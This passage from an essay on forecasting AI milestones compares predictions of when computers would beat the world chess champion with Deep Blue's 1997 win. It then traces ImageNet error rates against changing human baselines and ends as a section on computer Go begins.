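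According to the Computer History Museum, computers' wins over grandmasters in the late 1980s had made the champion's defeat seem within reach. Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta briefly shared this optimism, writing in the foreword to the book that Thompson (1990) prefaced that it might take "a few years" to defeat Kasparov. A year later, both were much more cautious in their statements for a conference panel, printed in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991). Marsland expected the champion to lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25, by 2016. Schaeffer believed that conventional methods would fail to win a match "for a long time to come".

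Schaeffer's reason was that anyone could still set up positions that a program did not understand at all, and he thought a thousandfold increase in speed would not help. He soon had evidence from checkers. In August 1992 the champion Marion Tinsley beat Chinook, a program with deep search and large endgame databases, by four wins to two. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that brute force alone would not defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers. There seemed to be a strong case for extending this conclusion to chess, which is more complex. But when a machine wins also depends on how well the best people play, and a program can win without understanding every position if it can avoid the ones it plays badly.

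In March 1993 Hyatt also moved his forecast later, from 2000 to the decade from 2010 to 2020. He explained why with a problem that had puzzled him for years, the isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Sometimes such a pawn reaches the end of the board and wins the game, and sometimes the opponent surrounds and captures it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to cover both sides bringing up their pieces, so it relied on a general rule that such pawns are good. In a tournament two weeks earlier, the program had acquired one and tied itself up so badly defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw.

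He thought programs already searched deeply enough but needed better knowledge. In his view, general rules like the one about passed pawns would make them stronger than masters but not stronger than Kasparov. Recent results were consistent with his view. Deep Thought had scored 2½ out of 7 against German grandmasters in Hannover in 1991, according to Regan's list of matches, and in 1993 Larsen beat its successor by 2½ to 1½. Anyone following the machine's results could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

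Readers of the same Usenet group applied the speed rule themselves. Richard Title calculated that a new Pentium processor would be about four times as fast as the chips then in use. This would add less than one ply of search depth, so a 2400 program would reach 2600 at best. He concluded that a desktop computer was not yet at Kasparov's level. In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, and he won when Hitech did so. He then bet his winnings, double or nothing, that a program would reach world champion status by the end of 1995. That deadline passed six weeks before Deep Blue's first game against Kasparov.

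Kasparov went further than any of the pessimists. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" he told a French magazine in 1989, in an interview translated in Winter's *Chess and Computers*. He said no program would surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. He made a better argument to the Deep Thought team in 1990, saying that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, but that he and Anatoly Karpov could prepare specifically for its weaknesses. The 1996 match partly supported this, since he changed his style after losing the first game and did not lose another. An obvious limit of the argument was that the programmers could study him too.

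### The chart in Russell and Norvig's textbook

The best-known chess forecast of the period appeared in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards and extrapolated them, correctly predicting that a program would surpass Kasparov in 1997.

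Extrapolating from the ratings available five years earlier gives a similar result. A line from MacHack's 1523 in 1967 to Deep Thought's 2552 in 1990 rises by 45 points a year and reaches 2800, roughly Kasparov's rating at the time, in 1996. Raising the threshold by 150 points to allow for the American scale moves the date to 1999. A line that starts from Belle's 2200 in 1983 rises by 50 points a year and reaches the two thresholds in 1995 and 1998.

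One would therefore expect this method to give a date of 1997, without any special insight. Getting the exact year still took some luck, because the four lines drawn from the 1990 data give dates spread over five calendar years. The textbook also appeared only two years before the event, when IBM was openly preparing its challenge. Levy's curve was a harder test of trend extrapolation, since he drew it in 1986, before any computer had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament.

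### The same forecasters with and without a curve

The table sets out the main forecasts in the order in which people made them.

| Made in | Forecaster | Basis | Year of the champion's defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Levy | performance ratings, 1967 to 1985 | 1994 |
| May 1989 | Hsu | judgement | 1994 |
| May 1989 | Levy | judgement | 2014 |
| May 1989 | Edmonton poll, 43 people | judgement | median about 2000 |
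| June 1989 | McCarthy | known methods and faster hardware | by 1999 |
| 1989 | Kasparov | judgement | never |
| February 1990 | Adams | none given | by 1994 |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | none given | by 1998 |
| October 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | planned speed and points per ply | perhaps 1992 |
| 1991 | Marsland | expected hardware | by 2016 |
| 1993 | Hyatt | weaknesses seen in play | 2010 to 2020 |
| 1995 | Russell and Norvig | ratings since 1965 | 1997 |

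Levy and Hsu each gave two dates for a computer world champion, one calculated and one based on personal judgement. The date from Levy's curve was three years before Deep Blue's win in 1997, and the date he personally expected was 17 years after it. Results up to the time of the Edmonton poll had not discredited the curve. Deep Thought's performance rating was a little over 2600, only slightly below the trend line through earlier performances. Levy had spent two decades beating programs, and that experience probably influenced him more than the graph.

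Hsu's judgement was more accurate than the speed calculation. At Edmonton he predicted 1994, while the calculation accompanied a hope of 1992. Levy and Hsu used different kinds of curve, though. Levy plotted ratings against calendar years, so his slope already included past delays, cancelled projects and idle years. The Deep Thought team plotted strength against speed and took the date from its own building schedule, and delays in that schedule accounted for most of the forecast's error.

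Between 1989 and 1993, Hyatt, Marsland and Schaeffer all moved their forecasts later, further from the correct date, as they learned more about what programs did badly. They identified the programs' weaknesses well. After the 1996 match, Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who trained Deep Blue, told Chabris that it "still doesn't play chess that well". Their mistake was to assume that programmers had to fix these weaknesses before a machine could win.

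## The 1997 Deep Blue match and how the chess forecasts scored

Most experts expected Garry Kasparov to easily win his second match against Deep Blue, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. He had beaten it 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, and his rating had since risen to 2820, then the highest of his career. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that the usual prediction was that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six.

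For the rematch, IBM's team had doubled Deep Blue's speed to about 200 million positions a second, but it put more effort into chess knowledge because of how Kasparov had won the first match. With the score level after four games, he had worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that people learn during a match and computers hardly do. His team therefore built more knowledge into the chips and made it adjustable, so that they could change the machine's priorities between games. They also prepared in secret, which left Kasparov with little to study.

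Kasparov won the first game. He resigned the second after Deep Blue thoroughly outplayed him, but analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw from the final position. He later suggested that people might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in that game. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

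If Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3–3. Luck matters a lot over six games. If half of all games end in draws, as three of the six did in New York, a machine as strong as Kasparov would win a six-game match outright 39% of the time. A machine 100 Elo points stronger would win 77% of the time, and one 100 points weaker would still win 9% of the time. Anyone who predicted 1997 therefore needed some luck as well as a good method.

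Observers disagreed about who had played better. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had, but that he failed to convert his chances. Regan got a different result by comparing the moves with those chosen by a later program, Rybka 3, and converting their accuracy into ratings. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260. The 265-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about 320. The method also measures accuracy more than how difficult each player made the game for the other, so Kasparov's low rating may partly reflect how hard Deep Blue was to play against.

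Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, placed Deep Blue clearly among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. This is about as strong a claim as six games can support.

### How far off the forecasts were

In his article, Levy also reviewed two decades of predictions to see who had been nearly right and by what margin. He then compared the predictions with two extrapolations, one based on positions examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength.

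One forecast of the second kind came from Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech won the Pennsylvania championship in July 1988. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, Berliner (1988) calculated that the best programs had gained 965 rating points in the 22 years since MacHack, or about 45 a year. If that rate continued, he expected a computer world champion by 1998. His 1990 objection to relying on deeper search alone is consistent with this forecast, because the yearly trend already included gains from the programs' chess knowledge.

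The table compares the main forecasts with two events, the 1997 match and the point when a program's rating passed the human record, which AI Impacts dates to 2006. A minus sign means the forecast date was too early. For forecasts with a deadline, such as "by 1998", the error is measured from the deadline, even though an earlier win also made the forecast true.

| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Error against 1997, in years | Error against 2006, in years |
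|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | by 1967 | −30 | −39 |
| Levy's curve | 1986 | 1994 | −3 | −12 |
| Berliner | 1988 | by 1998 | +1 | −8 |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | −3 | −12 |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | −2 | −11 |
| Hyatt | 1989 | 2000 | +3 | −6 |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | +3 | −6 |
| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | 2005 | +8 | −1 |
| Levy's own judgement | 1989 | 2014 | +17 | +8 |
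| McCarthy | 1989 | by 1999 | +2 | −7 |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | −3 | −12 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | +1 | −8 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | −5 | −14 |
| Marsland | 1991 | by 2016 | +19 | +10 |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | +13 to +23 | +4 to +14 |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | 1997 | 0 | −9 |

Three of these forecasts extrapolated a trend in ratings. Levy's 1986 forecast, made 11 years before the match, was off by three years. Berliner's, made nine years before, was off by one, and Russell and Norvig's, made two years before, had the right year. Apart from Simon and Newell's, the other forecasts ranged from five years too early to as much as 23 years too late, and Kasparov had said it would never happen.

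The trend lines lose their advantage if the event is dated to 2006. By that date they were eight to 12 years early, while the mean of the Edmonton poll was one year off and Levy's pessimistic guess of 2014 was eight years late. Some people did have the later event in mind. In the Usenet discussion that Phelps and Whitley took part in, Jay Whitley took the poll's question to mean the point when a computer was demonstrably better than the champion and had a higher rating. On that reading, the experts at Edmonton were too optimistic on the whole, since their median answer was six years early.

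### From one match to lasting superiority

The best players could still draw matches against computers for several years after Deep Blue's win. Regan's list of later matches includes a 4–4 draw between Vladimir Kramnik and Deep Fritz in 2002. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. But the machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

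The ratings of commercial programs give almost the same date. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs from thousands of games they play against each other on standard hardware at tournament speed, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Progress on its list was regular from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress, which came partly from new hardware. The top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, the year AI Impacts uses for the crossing. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), a blog post on how chess programs scale with computing power, puts the crossing a year earlier, with Shredder 9.

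The list's link to human ratings is weak, but the top rating rose by about 58 points a year, so a 100-point error in the link would move the date of lasting superiority by less than two years. The match results also point to 2005 or 2006, so that date is fairly secure. The first match win could easily have come at a different time.

### What the ratings alone implied

A simple hindcast is to draw a straight line from MacHack, rated about 1500 in 1967, through each later official rating and extend it to 2800, roughly Kasparov's level in 1990. Hsu and colleagues gave the later ratings, which are for the Northwestern program, Belle and Deep Thought.

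These ratings are on the American scale. Levy put it 150 points above the international scale, and Hsu and colleagues implied a gap of about 100, so the table also uses thresholds of 2950 and 2900.

| Latest rating | Gain per year | Threshold 2800 | Threshold 2900 | Threshold 2950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 in 1979 | 42 points | 1998 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 2200 in 1983 | 44 points | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 |
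| 2552 in 1990 | 46 points | 1995 | 1998 | 1999 |

Correcting for the difference in rating scales makes each forecast date two to four years later. With the 1983 data, the uncorrected threshold happens to give the correct year, 1997, while with the 1990 data the threshold of 2900 comes closest. The rise in the top human rating matters less, adding only nine or ten months. Bobby Fischer's 2785 was the record when Belle became a master, and Kasparov had reached 2820 by the time of the match.

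The choice of endpoints can cause much larger errors. Berliner gave MacHack's rating as about 1440, and starting the 1979 line there instead of at 1500 moves the forecast from 1998 to 1996. A line that ends at the Northwestern program's 1976 rating of 1800 rises by only 33 points a year and reaches 2800 in 2006. That is nine years after the match but, by coincidence, the year computers gained lasting superiority.

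Short stretches of data give even worse forecasts. Hitech's rating rose from 2233 in October 1985 to 2359 in July 1986, and at that rate a machine would have reached 2800 in 1989. Over the next two years it gained only 46 points, a rate that would have delayed 2800 until 2005. Berliner attributed the fast rise to early opponents who took Hitech lightly and threw away winning positions, and the slowdown to later opponents who collected its games and studied its weaknesses. The machine's strength had probably changed much more steadily than its rating.

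Deep Blue was about as strong in 1997 as the long trend up to 1990 implied, or somewhat stronger. Extending the line from MacHack through Deep Thought gives a rating of about 2870 for 1997, which is 2720 to 2770 on the international scale. Regan's estimate for Deep Blue, 2660 to 3040, includes that range.

### What the extra speed was worth

The rematch allows a second test of the two rules for converting speed into strength. Deep Blue now examined 200 million positions a second, 267 times Deep Thought's 750,000, or about eight doublings. Deep Thought's performance rating was about 2600.

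| | 80 points per doubling | 40 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Projected rating, American scale | 3245 | 2920 |
| Projected rating, international scale | 3095 to 3145 | 2770 to 2820 |
| Expected score against Kasparov at 2820, out of 6 | 5.1 | 2.8 |

The 80-point rule is close to the one behind the 1990 projection of 3400, whereas Robinson had used 40 points. Deep Blue's match score of 3½ and Regan's upper limit of 3040 for its play are both consistent with a gain of 40 points and inconsistent with 80. Even 40 may be too high for speed alone, because Deep Blue's improved chess knowledge must have added something. However, Hsu later gave Deep Thought's rating as more than 2650 over 25 games, which would raise every projection by 50 points.

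Moravec published a chart of machine ratings that appears to support the larger gain. The ratings rise steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold, or about 82 points per doubling. But this average covers four decades and includes all the gains from better software. AI Impacts also could not trace the ratings to a source. Regan points out that in a related chart by Moravec, which plots rating against search depth, the machines up to Deep Thought's successor lie close to a straight line, but Deep Blue falls well below it.

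Moravec also used the result to support his estimates of when computers would match the brain. He estimated that Deep Blue had about 3% of a human brain's processing power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. Nobody had measured that efficiency, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence for his method.

The best evidence on diminishing returns came three years after the Deep Blue match. Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself. To check that the setup was fair, he made the two sides identical in 2,500 games, and White scored 51.4%. In the other 14,650, one side searched one ply deeper than the other. These games made up seven matches of at least 1,050 games each, ranging from 6 plies against 5 to 12 against 11.

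The seventh ply added 169 rating points, the ninth 118 and the twelfth 84. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games throughout, but its wins fell from 56% in the shallowest match to 36% in the deepest as draws increased. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that an extra ply added less at nine to 12 plies than at six to eight. He could not determine the exact shape of the decline, and he had tested only one program.

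Hsu and colleagues had expected four extra plies to add 800 points to Deep Thought's rating. In Heinz's experiment, the last four plies added a total of 415. Programs count depth differently, so the comparison is rough, but using Heinz's figure would have reduced the projection from 3400 to about 3015. A forecaster in 1990 had no such data. The Szabos had run nearly 7,000 games on two home computers by 1988, so large samples were possible, but not at 12 plies on the computers of the time.

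### What IBM paid for

From Deep Thought in August 1988 to the match in May 1997, the speed of the best chess machine doubled about every 13 months. If it had doubled every 18 to 24 months instead, a machine would have reached Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second between 2000 and 2004. IBM's project therefore probably brought the match win forward by several years.

The difference came from custom chips. A general-purpose computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to process a position the way one of Hsu's chips did, and each chip handled 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Deep Blue's 480 chips could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, the speed the team had promised for 1992, but in practice the system managed a fifth of that. Hsu writes that more programming could have made it two to four times faster, but that the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

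Deep Blue also used only 30 processors, while IBM had built at least one supercomputer of the same type with more than 4,000. Hsu estimated that anyone willing to pay could have built a chess machine over a hundred times faster without improving the chips. The date of the match therefore depended partly on how much a company thought a win was worth. IBM put up a prize fund of $1.1 million and, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, estimated that it received $500 million of free publicity.

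Anyone who extended the chess rating curve was implicitly assuming that someone would keep providing unusual hardware, because the earlier record holders had also run on mainframes, supercomputers or special-purpose machines. IBM's investment kept computer chess on its old trend. Without it, the first win over a champion might have had to wait for commercial programs, which were still drawing with Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003.

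### New programs on old computers

Later tests show how much of the delay was due to software. The 2021 post on chess scaling reports an experiment that repeatedly halved the thinking time of Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and measured the loss of strength at each step over 100 to 1,000 games. Stockfish was rated 3302 when it examined 17.5 million positions a move, and it fell to Kasparov's level at roughly 100,000. Deep Blue had examined close to 40 billion a move, about 400,000 times as many.

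The post concludes that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer of 1997, about nine years before the programs of the time reached that level on such a machine. Its benchmarks allow an even earlier date. A 1989 personal computer ran Stockfish at about 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in the three minutes allowed for a tournament move, which corresponds to about 3000 points on the post's scale. This figure is rough because the scale is based on games between computers, and because old machines had very little memory. Regan cites a more direct comparison, in which a new program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times faster.

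In the same test, Stockfish lost only 14 rating points near the top of its range when its thinking time was halved. Between about 3200 and 2800, it lost around 100 points with each halving, more than under either of the rules from 1990. Robinson had assumed that returns from speed diminish above a certain rating. But Stockfish's returns diminished once it was already searching a great many positions, and with better software it reached that point at a much higher rating than Deep Blue's.

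## ImageNet error and the human baseline, 2010 to 2015

Chess forecasters had decades of ratings and a human champion to measure against. In 2012, someone forecasting image recognition had the results of three annual contests and no record of how well people did the same task. A Stanford researcher measured human performance in 2014, and Microsoft reported an error rate below the human one five months later.

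### The contest and its winners

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Entrants trained their software on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then used it to guess the categories of new photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden. PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest it was modelled on, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images that year.

Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning top-5 error for the first five years, counting only entries that used the training images provided.

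| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | 43% |

The organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the first three results come from somewhat different tests. They still consider the results comparable because the size of the task stayed the same. The categories and test images did not change after 2012.

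Before 2012, engineers of the winning programs designed a way to describe an image, for instance by the directions of the edges in each small patch, and a separate program learned to sort the descriptions into categories. The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton instead trained a convolutional neural network, which learned both the descriptions and the sorting from the pixels. Early layers in such a network pass small filters over the image to detect simple patterns, which later layers combine into more complex ones. The Toronto network had 60 million adjustable numbers. Graphics processors made it practical to train, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made it less likely to memorise the training images. The basic design went back to at least 1998, but ImageNet supplied enough labelled photographs to train a large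 version.

The runner-up in 2012 used the older methods and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Without the Toronto entry, progress would have appeared to stop. Most teams switched to neural networks in 2013 and almost all used them in 2014. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

### What the error rates implied

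Researchers later used a human error rate of 5.1% as the threshold. The table shows when a forecaster who already knew that figure would have expected software to reach it. Each forecast extends the average annual change from 2010 to the latest contest, either as a constant percentage or as a constant number of percentage points.

| Data up to | Average yearly fall | Crossing date, constant percentage | Crossing date, straight line |
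|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8.5% | 2029 | 2020 |
| 2012 | 24% | 2016 | 2014 |
| 2013 | 25% | 2016 | 2014 |
| 2014 | 30% | 2015 | 2014 |

Microsoft reported the first result below 5.1% in February 2015. The constant-percentage forecast therefore gave a date 14 years too late using data to 2011, and about a year too late with the 2012 result included.

The forecast of 2029 was almost worthless even in 2011, because it rested on a single year's change. If the 2011 error had been one percentage point lower, the forecast would have been 2023, and if it had been one point higher, 2044. The change of categories that year could easily have changed the error by one point.

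The 2012 result cut error from 25.8% to 16.4%, which would have taken about five years at the earlier rate. A forecaster could then expect software to reach 5.1% in 2025 if progress returned to the old rate, or in 2014 or 2015 if error kept falling by 36% a year. The forecast of 2016 in the table averages one slow year with one fast year, and there was no good reason to expect that average to continue.

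Forecasters had reasons to expect the faster rate. The Toronto team had beaten every other entry by almost ten percentage points with a method that other teams could copy, and few people had yet tried to improve it on this task. The gains continued in 2013. But even a forecaster who used only the 2012 and 2013 results would have calculated that error was falling by 29% a year and expected it to reach the human baseline in 2016.

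From 2012 onwards, the straight line gave better dates than the constant-percentage rule, although it is less sensible for an error rate because, extended from the 2014 result, it would have reached zero error before the end of 2015. It did better because error fell by a larger percentage in 2014 than before, so the constant-percentage rule predicted too slow a decline. A forecaster would have been right to reject the straight line beforehand, so its success is poor evidence that the date was foreseeable.

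### How one researcher set the human baseline

The 5.1% figure is the error rate of Andrej Karpathy, the better of the organisers' two annotators, who worked in the Stanford lab that ran the contest. He became curious about human performance when Google's 6.7% result came out in late August 2014. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built for the test. It showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example images. The list grouped similar categories together, and the user could search it by name before choosing five.

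Human error was above zero even though people had supplied the original labels, because the labellers had a simpler task. To collect pictures of Border terriers, for example, the organisers searched the web for the name and asked paid workers whether each result showed a Border terrier. Karpathy had to pick the right category out of 1,000, more than 120 of which were types of dog.

Karpathy first thought of using online workers or paid students, then organised a labelling session with colleagues who already knew the dataset, but they found it too hard. He used the Google program's guesses to cut the list of categories to about 100, but people still got 13 to 15% of the images wrong. In the end he did most of the work himself. After practising, he labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, roughly 25 hours of work. He enjoyed only the first 200 or so. Google's program got 6.8% of the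 same images wrong, 1.7 percentage points more than Karpathy.

The second annotator, who had practised much less, labelled 258 images and got 12.0% wrong, while Google's program got 5.8% of the same images wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute almost half of the annotator's errors to not noticing that the correct category was on the list. If the organisers had tested only this person, they would have concluded that software passed human level in 2013.

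Even Karpathy's sample was small, so the 95% range around his score is 4.0% to 6.2%. At the average rate of progress from 2010 to 2014, software would take about 15 months to cross that range. The contest results were much more precise because they came from 100,000 images.

Practice could also have improved his score. He made about 76 errors. In 28, he confused closely related categories, mostly animals, and in 22 he did not know that a category existed or had seen too few examples of it. Without those 22 errors, his error rate would have been 3.6%.

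The organisers estimated how well people could do together from 204 images that both annotators had labelled. They counted an image as correct if either annotator had it right, which gave an error of 2.4%. This figure makes people look too accurate compared with the software, because the two annotators had up to ten guesses between them while the software had five. It also depends on just five images that both annotators missed.

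In February 2015 Karpathy added that human accuracy depends on people's effort and expertise, so it "is not a point". He thought a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3% error, with 2% as an optimistic limit. If error had continued to fall by 30% a year after the 2014 contest, software would have taken a little over two years to reach 3% and almost three and a half to reach 2%.

### What anyone could have forecast earlier

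Before September 2014, a forecaster had to guess the human error rate as well as the rate of progress. Using data through 2013, a forecaster who guessed 10% would have predicted that models would match people within a year, while one who guessed 2% would have predicted 2019. The missing human baseline was therefore a serious obstacle to forecasting even after the trend had become clear.

It was avoidable. Parikh and Zitnick (2010) had already compared people with software on several smaller image collections. Software came close to human accuracy on the simpler, more artificial collections but was far behind on realistic ones, including PASCAL. Karpathy's experiment took about a week, and a researcher could have done something similar when the contest began.

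Karpathy had done a quicker test with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten categories. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he reported that he classified 94% of 400 images correctly, compared with about 80% for the best software. He expected that getting software above 80% would be difficult, and thought it might eventually reach 85 to 90%. He gave no year, but his forecast implied that software would stay below his own score.

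He based his prediction on what he had noticed while labelling. The animals appeared in many poses and sizes, sometimes with only a head visible, and he thought the training set was too small to cover so much variety. By September 2014 the best networks were at about 92%, and in 2015 he noted that software had reached 95% and that his prediction was "way off". Robert Hyatt had made much the same mistake in chess when he identified real weaknesses in the programs of 1993 and concluded that they would take decades to beat the champion.

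In his 2014 post, Karpathy made another forecast without a year, writing that people would "soon" need significant effort, expertise and time to do better than the best software. By then he had his own score as the human baseline and five years of contest results, enough for a more exact forecast. If error had kept falling at its average rate since 2010, software would have matched his score about nine months after the 2014 contest, in the middle of 2015. At the latest year's rate, it would have taken six months, until late February 2015. Yet when several teams beat his score that February, he wrote that he was "astonished to see such rapid progress".

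The simple calculation would have been more accurate than his intuition, but only for forecasts made months ahead. He could not have used it to forecast much earlier, because the threshold was new and the rate of progress had changed two years before.

### The crossing in February 2015

On 6 February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set. The four Microsoft researchers described it as the first result to surpass human performance on the task. The error was 26% lower than that of Google's winning entry five months earlier.

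The improvement came from refining existing neural networks. In most image networks of the time, a unit output zero whenever its total input was negative. Kaiming He and colleagues let each unit pass on a fraction of a negative input, and the network learned that fraction during training. In a 14-layer test network, this reduced top-5 error from 13.3% to 12.8%. They also found a better way to choose a network's starting values, which let them train a 30-layer network that made no progress under an earlier method.

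The team reached 4.94% by combining the guesses of several networks, so the first result to beat the human baseline compared a group of programs with one person working alone. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than Karpathy's. Google researchers reported 4.8% later the same month, also with a combination of networks. Later in 2015, the Microsoft team built a 152-layer network that reached 4.49% by itself, according to AI Impacts, although this was on the validation images, a separate set whose labels researchers could see.

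Baidu, the Chinese search company, had reported an error rate of 5.98% in January and later claimed 4.58%. But its team had tested its software against the hidden labels far more often than other teams. Repeated testing lets a team keep whichever changes happen to suit those images, so the software's true error rate was probably higher than 4.58%.

Microsoft's error rate was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's, while the margin of error on his score was about 1.1 points in either direction. The result shows that software had matched him, but the gap was too small to show that software was better. It also gives little indication of how well a more practised person could have done.

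### New tests of people

The original scoring accepted only one label per photograph, so people and software could lose a point even if all five guesses named objects in the picture.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the comparison with five trained people and a stricter test. In a year-long experiment, they marked the correct categories for 40,000 images and gave people and software one guess per image, which counted if it matched any correct category. Only the newest models of 2020 did as well as the best of the five people, so by this measure software reached human level five years after Microsoft's announcement.

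The result also depended on what was in the picture. Shankar and colleagues found that people were still 4% more accurate than the best model on the 590 categories of objects, rather than living things. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection made by closely following the original method, people's lead on objects was about 11%. People did equally well on both collections, but every model did worse on the new one, which suggests that years of work on the original images had made the models look better than they were.

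Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model made on 20,000 of these images. After reviewing them as a panel, they decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. The title of their paper, *When does dough become a bagel?*, comes from an image of an unbaked bagel, for which the label was "dough" and the model's answer was "bagel".

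They then compared two models with the best person from the 2020 study on 1,000 images, using the corrected labels.

| | All categories | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both models scored higher overall than the best person, which puts the crossing in 2022 if it means beating that person rather than equalling them. But the leads were only 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, and even the larger one is close to what chance could produce. Without the corrections, ViT-3B scored 96.3% on the full 20,000 images, a point below the best person's 97.3% on the smaller set. The best person was also still slightly ahead on objects. The models gained their overall lead on living things, where people have to learn to tell many similar species and breeds apart.

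The models also made some mistakes that people would rarely make. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining errors would be obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Depending on the human score, the crossing date ranges over at least ten years.

| Human score used as the threshold | When software reached it |
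|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people, 19% top-5 error | 2012 |
| Second annotator, 12.0% top-5 error | 2013 |
| Karpathy, 5.1% top-5 error | February 2015 |
| Best of five trained people, one guess | equalled in 2020, passed in 2022 |
| The same person, objects only | not by 2022 |

The last two rows use a different test from the first three, so part of the delay comes from the change in scoring. A forecaster in 2013 could not have known which of these tests people would later treat as the important one.

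### Errors in the labels

Other researchers corrected the labels without setting a new human threshold. Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, rechecked the 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label wherever every model in a group predicted it, which left 24,889 images for people to review. Five raters judged whether each suggested label applied. Recent models had improved much less when measured against the new labels than they had seemed to. Some of the apparent progress had come from models learning patterns specific to the original labelling process.

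The most thorough check of the labels so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026), for which seven trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set with help from AI models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered 625 categories and found several correct labels for roughly 40% of the images and none for about 5%.

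Karpathy and his colleagues had noticed only about five wrong labels among 1,500 images, or 0.3%. They found these while reviewing the mistakes that Karpathy and Google's program had made, so they would have missed any wrong label that both had reproduced.

There is good evidence that software learned to reproduce wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models, including EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. EVA-02 was more accurate overall, at 91% to GPT-5.4's 78%. But on images whose single correct label differed from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%.

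The 2026 study did not set a new human baseline, so it gives no new crossing date, but it affects how to interpret the old one. Microsoft's software disagreed with the labels on only 4.94% of the images in the 2015 test set. If 12% of those labels were also wrong, the software's five guesses must have included the wrong label for more than half of the mislabelled images. The same would be true of Karpathy, who had learned the categories from ImageNet's own example photographs. Both scores would then partly measure how well each had learned the dataset's mistakes.

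## Forecasts for computer Go, 1997 to 2015

Forecasters of computer Go could use the long-established rankings of human players as a baseline. The programs' strength was harder to measure because they rarely entered human tournaments. Until 2006, no method reliably made Go programs stronger when they ran on faster computers. Forecasts made between 1997 and 2015 of when a machine would become champion ranged from 2015 to about 2097.

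### Why chess methods failed

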